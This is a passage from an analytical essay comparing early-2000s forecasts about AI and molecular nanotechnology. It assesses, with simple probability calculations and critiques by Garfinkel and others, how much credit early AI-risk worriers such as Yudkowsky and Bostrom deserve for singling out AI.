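However, reaching the lower figure did not produce intelligence. Bostrom wrote in the same 2005 note that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, while molecular nanotechnology had "begun to pick up steam" and was attracting more money and attention. In 2008 he still knew of no major breakthrough in AI, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. Someone who relied on these notes could reasonably have thought that nanotechnology was making progress and AI was not. They would have had to look more closely at the budgets to see that most of the nanotechnology money was going to research other than molecular nanotechnology.

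### Products to sell along the way

Bostrom argued that companies would keep improving AI because every step towards superintelligence brought "enormous economic payoffs". He also saw no natural point at which opponents could persuade everyone to stop. Moravec could already cite products, including programs that read printed text, sorted handwritten mail and took dictation.

Yudkowsky built a business plan on the same idea. He proposed to sell AI first as a tool for finding mistakes in code, and later as part of the programming language itself. By his account, information technology made up half of US capital spending, so even a modest cut in the cost of writing software would be worth a lot. He expected the profits to create an industry that would improve the AI.

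Nanotechnology had no similar sequence of products. A machine that can put one atom in the right place is useful to physicists but to few other customers, and a nanofactory becomes valuable only when nearly all of it works. Zyvex had to sell tools and materials instead of the assembler it had planned. This difference strongly favoured AI and was visible by 2000.

The contrary evidence was AI's commercial record. Yudkowsky avoided promising to replace human experts because that promise had attracted investors before and had failed. Włodzisław Duch, a computational intelligence researcher who also commented on Moravec's paper, recalled that the organisers of the "fifth generation" project had stressed how many logical inferences per second their machines would make, and said that not much had come of the project. An investor in 2000 could reasonably have concluded that people had spent decades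 wrongly predicting that AI would soon be profitable.

Moravec argued that AI had stagnated because its researchers had spent thirty years working with roughly the computing power of an insect's brain. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second. In the early years, a few AI centres had the largest computers available. Funding then fell and the number of research groups grew, so each group bought cheaper machines. By 1990, a group could get the same speed from a $1,000 personal computer.

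Supporters of nanotechnology also excused the field's slow progress, saying that nobody had paid for the experiments. The excuse for AI was better because people could test it without a special grant. If slow computers had been the obstacle, AI should have improved as computers got faster. Moravec claimed that this was already happening. The power available to a single AI program had grown about 500-fold between 1990 and 1998, and over the same period machines had become able to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP had also proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

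Hanson pointed out that Moravec's examples came from vision, speech, handwriting and chess, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought those fields needed faster computers. These researchers worked instead on problems where they thought the program lacked knowledge, and faster computers might do little for such problems. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both a lot of computing power and a lot of knowledge. He still thought computing power determined how fast AI progressed, but conceded that other obstacles would matter more if a few researchers suddenly got enormous machines. Hanson's objection was a good reason in 1998 to doubt that better speech recognition would lead to general intelligence.

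### Cheap experiments and many experimenters

An AI researcher could test an idea by running a program. Moravec had sometimes borrowed a few dozen office computers over the holidays and left a learning program running on them for weeks. Anyone can copy a trained program at almost no cost, whereas a mechanosynthesis researcher has to prepare another clean surface before repeating a result.

In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec made a simple model of how to spend a fixed budget. He imagined 1,000 AI researchers with ordinary workstations, and assumed that the price of computing power would halve every year. They would have computers as powerful as a brain in year 20. If the funders kept only ten researchers and bought them supercomputers, those ten would have that much power in year 14. Moravec thought they would probably fail anyway, because ten people couldn't do enough trial and error. "A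 lot of the contributions depend on luck," he wrote, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets." Hanson replied that the model needed estimates of how many trials success would take and how much each would cost. Hanson was right, because the model predicts when the computers would be ready but not whether 1,000 people would be enough.

AI also benefited from a much larger industry that was improving computers for other reasons. Bostrom estimated that companies spent $20–30 billion a year on microchip research and development, and AI researchers gained from that work whenever they bought a new machine. Work on assemblers had no comparable outside help, and hardly anyone was doing it, despite the large budgets for other kinds of nanotechnology.

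AI therefore also had the advantages of cheaper experiments and a larger field. Moravec described both, though he did not compare them with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky came closest to a direct comparison. He believed that money and programmers could speed up AI by ten or fifteen years, perhaps enough for it to arrive before nanotechnology.

These advantages were easy to overestimate. AI experiments were cheap partly because they were small, and results from small experiments could be misleading. Engineers usually trained neural networks by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. Bostrom wrote that this worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose dramatically as networks grew. He also doubted that a system in the real world could usually get such detailed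 feedback on its errors. His view was reasonable given the evidence, but researchers later used backpropagation to train AlexNet and the language models that followed it.

Larger machines were not always better either. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors exchanged data slowly, so he never got more than about 40 million instructions per second from it, only about twice the speed of the ordinary computer on his desk, which ran at 20 million.

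AI also had low standing. When another commentator asked why nobody spent $20 million on a computer for AI, Moravec compared AI with atomic physics before the Second World War, an oddball subject with little support. He said that only "a small circle of irrelevant goofballs" expected anything as important as the atomic bomb from it.

### Brains and cells

Both technologies had an example in nature, but AI's was closer to the goal. The brain already has the general intelligence that AI researchers hoped to create, which proved that it was physically possible. Cells contain molecular machines, but these are softer and more limited than the ones nanotechnology's proponents envisioned, so they did not prove that those machines were possible.

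Moravec also used evolution as evidence that AI was within reach. Natural selection had produced human intelligence through small steps, each useful to the animal that had it, and by his estimate this had taken at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments. He argued that engineers could follow a similar series of steps and occasionally look at biological solutions. But Drexler himself had argued that evolution could not easily reach an assembler by small steps, so engineers had no complete evolutionary path to follow.

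Bostrom inferred from studies of the brain that the cortex, its outer layer, starts out as a fairly general learning device and might use as few as two or three learning rules. When researchers redirected visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age used the visual part of the brain to read Braille. If the cortex did learn this way, programmers would not have to write every human ability by hand.

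This clue was significant but not decisive. Dolphins and whales have much larger cortices than humans but no abstract language, so a large general learning device is clearly not enough to produce it. Bostrom thought some fairly simple difference could explain this. His "wild guess" was that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough to copy the brain's methods. Duch was more doubtful, because researchers could simulate a few neurons well or many crudely, but not many well. The breakthrough did come in 2012, with the neural network AlexNet, but its builders had not waited for neuroscientists to work out the brain's learning rules.

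Yudkowsky, whose organisation later did the most to make AI the main worry, expected AI to need many specialised parts. In the plan he drafted before the Singularity Institute began in July 2000, he wrote that AI was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", nor of simple principles and a lot of knowledge. When a critic told him in 1999 that his design looked like classical AI, he answered that its modules contained small pieces of code for subjects such as causality and similarity, not stores of facts. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) still described general intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of specialised processes. Today's language models instead apply fairly simple learning methods to enormous amounts of data and computing power, which is close to what he had ruled out. Moravec came much nearer in 1998, when he predicted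 that large computers would process large sets of training examples and that manufacturers would copy the results into many robots. Part of the route was therefore foreseeable, but Yudkowsky chose AI as his priority while expecting it to work differently.

### What the experts thought

Expert opinion gave an observer little reason to prioritize AI over nanotechnology. Moravec admitted that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1970s his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought computers were already fast enough. McCarthy believed the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

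In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) described the usual sceptic as accepting that computers will be powerful enough but doubting that anyone will know how to use that power. He also quoted Max More, who had found that far more people doubted human-level AI than doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow it. Someone who dismissed nanotechnology because most chemists and physicists dismissed it would have dismissed AI by the same rule.

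Experts doubted the two technologies for different reasons. Smalley argued that physics and chemistry made Drexler's assembler impossible. The AI researchers Moravec described mostly thought that human-level machines were very far off, and the existence of brains made it harder for them to say "never". But the physicist Roger Penrose doubted that computers could reproduce human intelligence at all, and some critics of Drexler thought a limited form of his technology was possible. An observer could have seen a slight advantage for AI in this difference, though none of the 1998 papers and posts discussed here mentions it.

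University researchers sometimes took the subject seriously. In April 2000 Moravec, Joy and Ralph Merkle discussed it at a Stanford symposium with academics such as Douglas Hofstadter and John Holland. The Foresight Institute called the symposium the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years, which suggests that such debates were rare.

Even Vinge, the person most associated with the singularity, was unsure that programmers would succeed. During the Extropians' debate in September 1998, he ranked several futures by likelihood. He considered the most likely to be a sudden leap to superhuman intelligence in a network of many small devices. His second was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software. He ranked two others lower and tied them with each other: machines that make humans more intelligent, and a gradual merging of people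 and technology into a kind of superorganism.

The debate was mostly about how fast the world would change once superhuman minds existed. Hanson objected that computers had already become vastly faster over the past century without speeding up progress much. Finney (1998) answered that there might still be too little computing power to make a difference, and expected the total power of computers to overtake that of human brains within a few decades. He thought humanity's ability to solve problems might then grow a million-fold or more, if computers had problem-solving methods as good as people's. Hanson replied that this might mean a doubling about every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for the sudden change Vinge described. He also thought the history of AI suggested that success would need a great many small insights, accumulated over years. Yudkowsky thought instead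 that AI usually advanced through breakthroughs separated by bottlenecks. He treated speech recognition, where researchers had the right principles but too little computing power, as a special case.

Bostrom had offered an analysis of nanotechnology and uploading, but Hanson set it aside to keep the discussion on Vinge's ideas. So the people best placed to compare the prospects of AI and nanotechnology spent much of the debate on a different question.

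### Which reasons did the early worriers use?

By 2000, an observer could have favored AI over nanotechnology because computers were getting faster and AI had products to sell, cheap experiments and a larger field. The comparison between brains and cells added some support. These were good reasons to expect AI to keep improving, though nobody could say when it would reach human level. They were not strong enough to justify confidence that AI would come first.

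In 1998, Moravec and Bostrom used several of these reasons to argue that human-level AI was possible within a few decades. They did not use them to argue that it would arrive before nanotechnology. Bostrom's paper mentions nanotechnology mainly as a way to build faster computers or copy a human brain. In 2002, he ranked nanotechnology above AI as a cause of sudden extinction. Joy took the same advances in electronics as a sign that both intelligent robots and assemblers were coming.

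Yudkowsky came closest to using them to choose between the two, but he still expected nanotechnology to arrive first if nobody intervened.

The estimates of computing power may even have made nanotechnology look more urgent than AI. They gave people reason to think human-level AI would have to wait for better computers, perhaps until the 2020s. Drexler's date of 2015 for nanotechnology had less evidence behind it, but nobody had a measured trend that could show it was too early.

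Two arguments about superintelligence did not depend on any of these features. The one that later did the most to keep people focused on AI was that a superintelligence would control every other technology. The other was den Otter's point that people could not recover from a hostile superintelligence. Both concern how much power a superintelligence would have, and gave no reason to expect that AI researchers would soon have something that worked.

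## How much credit does one success in a list of worries earn?

Now that researchers have built AI systems that work, many people credit those who worried early about AI with foresight. The same circles also worried about nanotechnology, engineered plagues, physics accidents and the chance that someone would shut down the simulation they might be living in. Anyone who names enough dangers will probably be right about one, so the credit they deserve depends heavily on how many they named and how firmly they singled out AI.

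### What counts as being right

The worriers expected AI to become very powerful, and it has. They wanted more people to fear it, and more people do. They also thought it might kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future, which hasn't happened.

The growth in AI's abilities is the clearest success. The spread of fear about AI is a poorer test of whether the worriers were right, because a movement can win converts even when it is wrong. In this case, the worriers campaigned to spread the fear, and their donors helped pay for it.

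It is too early to count the absence of an AI catastrophe as a failed prediction. The median participant in the 2008 Oxford survey gave superintelligent AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction before 2100. If that risk were spread evenly over the 92 years, the chance of extinction by 2026 would have been about 1%. Someone who believed the estimate should have been about 99% sure that humanity would survive until 2026, and a sceptic who put the risk at zero should have been 100% sure. Because these predictions are so close, humanity's survival is hardly any evidence about which of them was right.

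Yudkowsky's forecast of a nanowar before 2015 can be judged a failure because it had a deadline. Suppose someone had given such a war an 80% chance by then and a sceptic had given it 1%. The sceptic would have given the actual outcome, no nanowar, about five times the probability that the other forecaster did (99% against 20%).

Nobody will be able to look back on an extinction forecast that came true. Bostrom warned in 2002 against treating humanity's survival so far as evidence that it is hard to wipe out. Even if intelligent life dies out on most planets like Earth, anyone who looks back will be on a planet where it survived. A practical alternative is to score claims that living people can check, such as whether anyone has built an assembler or whether AI can write software.

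Some correct predictions deserve almost no credit. Participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey gave a 60% chance that a single natural pandemic would kill at least a million people before 2100. COVID-19 killed that many within a year, so the prediction came true if the virus had a natural origin. But epidemiologists had expected something similar for decades, and a forecaster with no special insight could have copied them.

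### Six worries or one

A success is evidence of good judgment only if people with good judgment are more likely to have one than people without it. Suppose a forecaster who can't tell which worries will matter lists six, each with an independent 10% chance of becoming a major concern within 25 years. The list has a 47% chance of containing at least one success (1 − 0.9⁶). If a forecaster with good judgment would have at least one success 90% of the time, that result is about 1.9 times as likely with good judgment as without it (0.90 ÷ 0.47).

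Now suppose the forecaster singles out one worry. An undiscerning forecaster would be right 10% of the time. If a discerning forecaster would be right half the time, a correct pick is 5-to-1 evidence of discernment.

These ratios adjust an existing opinion. Someone who starts out thinking that one forecaster in five is discerning should raise their estimate for a particular forecaster from 20% to about 32% after a success somewhere in the list of six, or to about 56% after a success with the single worry.

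All these inputs are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them:

| Change in the assumptions | At least one success in six | One worry singled out |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 1.9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Each worry has a 5% chance | 3.4 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Each worry has a 20% chance | 1.2 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Discerning forecaster succeeds less often (70% with the list, 30% with one worry) | 1.5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

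The credit depends mostly on how likely each worry was to prove correct. Many AI researchers around 2000 thought human-level machines were centuries away, and would have considered even a 5% chance too high. Odds that low would make the early worriers' success more impressive.

On the other hand, the calculation assumes that an undiscerning forecaster picks worries at random, which nobody does. Bostrom suspected that people overrate the scenarios they know from films and novels, which he called "good-story bias". Audiences had been learning to fear intelligent machines from films for decades. If someone who simply likes dramatic technologies has a one in three chance of picking AI, and a discerning forecaster has a one in two chance, then picking AI favours discernment by only 1.5 to 1. I think this is a bigger problem for the 5 to 1 figure than any of the changes in the table.

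### Worries that rise and fall together

The 47% figure is also correct only if the six worries are independent. Nanotechnology and AI were not, since both needed better computers and people expected each to speed up the other. Suppose technology in general has a one in four chance of advancing quickly, and each worry has a 28% chance of becoming a major concern if it does but only a 4% chance if it doesn't. The average chance is still 10%, but successes now cluster, so an undiscerning list contains at least one only 38% of the time. If the discerning list still succeeds 90% of the time, the ratio rises from 1.9 to 2.4. The discerning list would probably succeed less often too, because fewer worries become major concerns when technology advances slowly, and that would cancel some of the gain.

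Worries can also compete for donors' and researchers' limited time and money. The argument that a superintelligence would control every other technology gave people a reason to drop their other worries. If only one of the six can become the leading concern, their chances add up to 60%, and a success in the list favours discernment by only 1.5 to 1.

The forecasters' judgments were also not independent. If a thousand people came to fear AI after reading Yudkowsky and Bostrom, their forecasts don't count as a thousand separate successes.

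People also chose to study the Extropians after knowing the outcome, partly because AI became important. If twenty groups each singled out a different worry with a 10% chance of proving right, there would be an 88% chance that at least one was right, even if none of them had any insight, and that group would get the attention. The 5 to 1 ratio still applies to a group that was right, but the starting odds that it was discerning may be low. If one group in twenty was discerning, the group that gets the attention has only about a 21% chance of being that one.

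### The broad lists up to 2008

Bostrom's 2002 paper has 23 entries. Four are catch-alls for unforeseen dangers, which leaves 19 specific ones, including hostile aliens and a world government that stops technological progress. If each had a 10% chance of success, a list of 19 chosen without skill would contain at least one success 86% of the time. A success would then favor skill over chance by only about 1.2 to 1, even if a skilled forecaster were certain to have one. Bostrom considered several of his entries very unlikely, so 10% is too high for many of them. At an average of 3%, the chance of at least one success falls to 44%, close to the original example.

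The 2008 survey listed eight kinds of disaster and let participants add their own. They suggested asteroids, electromagnetic pulses, bad crisis management, contamination brought back by space probes and "degradation of quality assurance", among others. A group that lists so many different risks earns little credit for including AI, and even less if it ranked another risk at least as high.

However, the people who made these lists never claimed that most of the entries would happen. In the Oxford survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, was 19%. If six independent worries each have a 10% chance of coming true, the most likely result is that none does, and exactly one does about 35% of the time. Five misses out of six are therefore no sign of bad judgment.

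Some of the scientists behind the first atomic bomb test had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counted it as an existential risk at the time, because people have to act on what they know. He estimated the total existential risk at 25% or more, and argued that the subject would deserve very serious attention even at about 1%. He left supervolcanoes, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts off his list because he thought they were too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster.

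This is a good defence of listing nanotechnology, but if misses don't count against a list of unlikely dangers, a single hit can't count for much in its favour. Checking whether the dangers someone rates at 10% happen 10% of the time, rather than 5%, would take about a hundred independent cases, and no list of existential risks has anywhere near that many.

The defence that lists of unlikely risks should mostly contain non-events also depends on how people respond to each entry. Freitas calculated how fast replicators could spread, which was a modest response to an uncertain danger. Yudkowsky predicted a date for nanowar and concluded that people should rush to build superhuman AI, even at a 50% risk of extinction. That defence doesn't apply to his response, because he treated nanowar as the likely outcome.

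On his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky describes a more sceptical response. If people are bad at predicting the distant future, perhaps they should ignore theories about it and concentrate on reducing suffering today. A broad list partly avoids this objection, because saying that a danger deserves some study takes much less foresight than saying when it will arrive.

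### Staking a career on AI

A few people later singled out AI and spent years of their working lives on it, so the 5 to 1 calculation fits them better.

Matthews, a former critic, defends the judgment of people who focused on AI early in *The AI people have been right a lot*. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Surprised by how much they talked about AI, he wrote a Vox article worrying that a speculative technology was distracting them from global poverty and animal welfare. Eleven years later, he says he was obviously wrong. He recalls meeting Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shaped the personality of its AI system, Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. He says they made "a really heavy personal bet" that AI would matter enormously.

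Matthews had assumed that if AI were a big deal, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding to it. The people he met were willing to act without seeing such a response. This distinguishes them from someone who only adds AI to a list of worries, because a person who might waste a decade on it has a strong reason to check the argument first.

But making a large commitment to a bet shows that someone is sincere, not that they are right. Phoenix and Treder founded an organisation to warn about nanotechnology, Von Ehr founded a company to build an assembler, and Drexler spent almost forty years on the subject. Their bets were also early, specific and backed by large commitments. If these circles placed two such bets, one on nanotechnology and one on AI, an undiscerning group would get exactly one right 18% of the time. A discerning group that is right half the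 time would do so 50% of the time. Getting exactly one right therefore favours discernment by about 2.8 to 1, roughly half the ratio for the AI bet considered alone.

Matthews's account is also limited by his memory. He says he doesn't remember everyone he talked to, and the three people he names all became prominent. He also acknowledges that Askell and Shlegeris had not yet switched to full-time work on AI safety in 2015. He now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has spent heavily on AI safety.

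Later forecasts also earn less credit. By 2015 AlexNet was three years old, and a well-informed outsider might have given AI a 30% chance of becoming a major concern. If a discerning forecaster would have been right 70% of the time by then, the likelihood ratio is only about 2.3 to 1. Betting on AI had also become less risky, because machine-learning skills were becoming valuable whether or not AI turned out to be dangerous. The Singularity Institute's staff in 2005 had taken a bigger risk on much less evidence. They deserve more credit for the success, but they had also made more failed forecasts.

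In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had long given little weight to some effective altruists because they reached very unusual conclusions from simple logic without deep investigation. He wrote on Open Philanthropy's site that he had come to see AI risk as "a major case where the community was early to highlight an important issue". He changed his mind before most people did, six years before ChatGPT, so he wasn't simply following public opinion. But no forecast about AI's dangers had come true by 2016. His own view of the subject's importance had changed, and he was crediting the community for having held that view before he did.

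### Giving up on nanotechnology

Another argument for good judgment is that Bostrom and Yudkowsky moved their attention to AI, and few of their colleagues still treat nanotechnology as an urgent danger in its own right. Someone attached to a favourite catastrophe will keep predicting it after the forecast dates have passed.

How much the shift from nanotechnology to AI counts in forecasters' favor depends on why they made it. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, notes that it isn't clear when Yudkowsky stopped believing that nanotechnology would soon cause extinction. Yudkowsky has disowned his early work and written at length about his mistakes, but Garfinkel found that he mostly explains why he took so long to see the danger of AI. Garfinkel could not recall him drawing lessons from the failed forecasts. A forecaster who admits getting the date wrong and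 explains how he has changed his method gives people much more reason to trust his next forecast than one who just moves on to another danger.

Still, moving on from nanotechnology was better than sticking with it. Nobody had built an assembler by 2015, so people who kept calling the risk urgent would have had a worse record than those who stopped.

### The case for luck

Garfinkel's essay is the main published assessment of Yudkowsky's record. He wrote it after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, because he thought too many people were adopting that view out of respect for Yudkowsky. His two clearest examples are Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction from nanotechnology and his belief that a small team could build a superhuman AI by about 2010. The Singularity Institute had started designing a programming language for that purpose, Flare, which according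 to its documentation would solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language".

Garfinkel also discusses a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson about how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team uses a few deep insights to write a program that can rewrite itself and quickly becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and accumulated knowledge. Garfinkel thinks the past decade fits Hanson's side better, although Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand that now looks like a dead end.

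The case for luck is that these people ranked nanotechnology above AI, got the dates of both wrong and misjudged how AI would work. They were right to worry about AI, but for reasons that had little to do with what later happened.

This argument is strongest against the forecasts of 1999 to 2001 and weaker against Yudkowsky's later argument about goals, which doesn't depend on how engineers build the AI. Garfinkel replies that early presentations of the argument about goals relied heavily on a sudden leap in ability, and that many researchers have since moved away from expecting one. Others still expect it, so this part of the record remains unsettled.

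Garfinkel calls his own examples cherry-picked and says that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. One commenter pointed out that the only two clear failures date from the same period, when Yudkowsky was about twenty. Garfinkel replies that youth is a limited excuse, because very few twenty-year-olds decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it, and because the old forecast closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one about AI.

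The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected more fundamentally. He thought people who open up a new subject can't be judged like weather forecasters, and that a mixed track record comes with doing so. He argued that most people with clean records have them because they never made big claims. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had been overconfident, but was still the best person in the world to listen to about AI risk from about 2004 to 2014.

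Garfinkel largely accepts that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but denies that this makes Yudkowsky's probabilities unusually reliable. The first person to take a theory seriously may have done so before the evidence justified it, and may later be too attached to it to judge it well. Both men can be right, because they are giving credit for different things. A newcomer in 2005 would have learned more about AI risk from Yudkowsky than from almost anyone else, but could still sensibly have ignored the dates he predicted.

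The difference matters to anyone deciding how to spend money. One participant in the discussion considered work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases. That work matters in only one case in 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, but it keeps more than half its value if the chance is below 50%. Even if someone deserves credit for noticing AI early, a donor can't tell from that which estimate to use.

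### Why a big success can be a bad sign

Bold forecasters have an advantage when people remember only the successes. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can indicate poor forecasting ability. They derived this from a formal model and found consistent results in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts. Forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains.

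Suppose that 5 out of 100 new technologies transform the world. A cautious forecaster predicts this for two of the 100 and is right once. A reckless one predicts it for 40 and is right three times. Anyone who counts only the successes will think the reckless forecaster is three times as good, but the reckless forecaster made 39 mistakes (37 false alarms and two misses) and the cautious one made five (one false alarm and four misses).

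If Yudkowsky was a reckless forecaster, he would have raised the alarm about AI whether or not the evidence was good, and his success would be little evidence of good judgment. We can find out by counting his false alarms. Nanotechnology is one clear example, but someone who raised the alarm about every new technology probably wouldn't have concentrated on AI for two decades. Denrell and Fang's result is a reason to check for false alarms, but it doesn't settle whether any particular person has good judgment.

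### What a proper record would need

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always warns of trouble and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argues that to earn a reputation, forecasters must publish unambiguous predictions in advance, with probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking.

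The early warnings about AI meet the first condition, since anyone can read them in the archives, but they mostly fail the others. In 2005, "AI will be extremely important" was vague enough that people could have claimed success for many different outcomes. Jotto999 credits Yudkowsky for betting with the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Bets are much easier to score, but two are a very small sample.

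A fairer survey would choose the forecasters without looking at their results. Luu tried to do this by taking Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and examining predictions old enough to check, though some futurists may be well known because of a famous success. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) revisits predictions that Drexler and six other Extropians made in 1995, including when people would be able to live indefinitely and when machines would eat asteroids and reproduce. Matthews, who now trusts the AI worriers much more than he did, cites these predictions as a case of speculation going "badly wrong".

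*Futurism's Track Record* suggests that futurists tend to be much better than educated opinion at judging what will be technically possible, but are often too optimistic about dates and show little ability to predict social consequences. The paper bases this on its author's impressions, not on a systematic study. The AI worriers fit the first two parts of this pattern well. If the third also applies to them, their success in predicting powerful AI is weaker support for their claims about what it will do to humanity.

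More recent forecasts come closer to what Jotto999 asks for. Matthews reports that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, both from effective altruist and AI risk circles, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. Their main error was to greatly underestimate how much AI companies would earn. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews puts the likely total at $650–700 billion. These predictions had dates and numbers, so people could check them within a couple of years. But Matthews chose the examples himself, and they test how well someone understands the AI industry, so a forecaster could get all of them right and still be wrong about whether AI will kill everyone.
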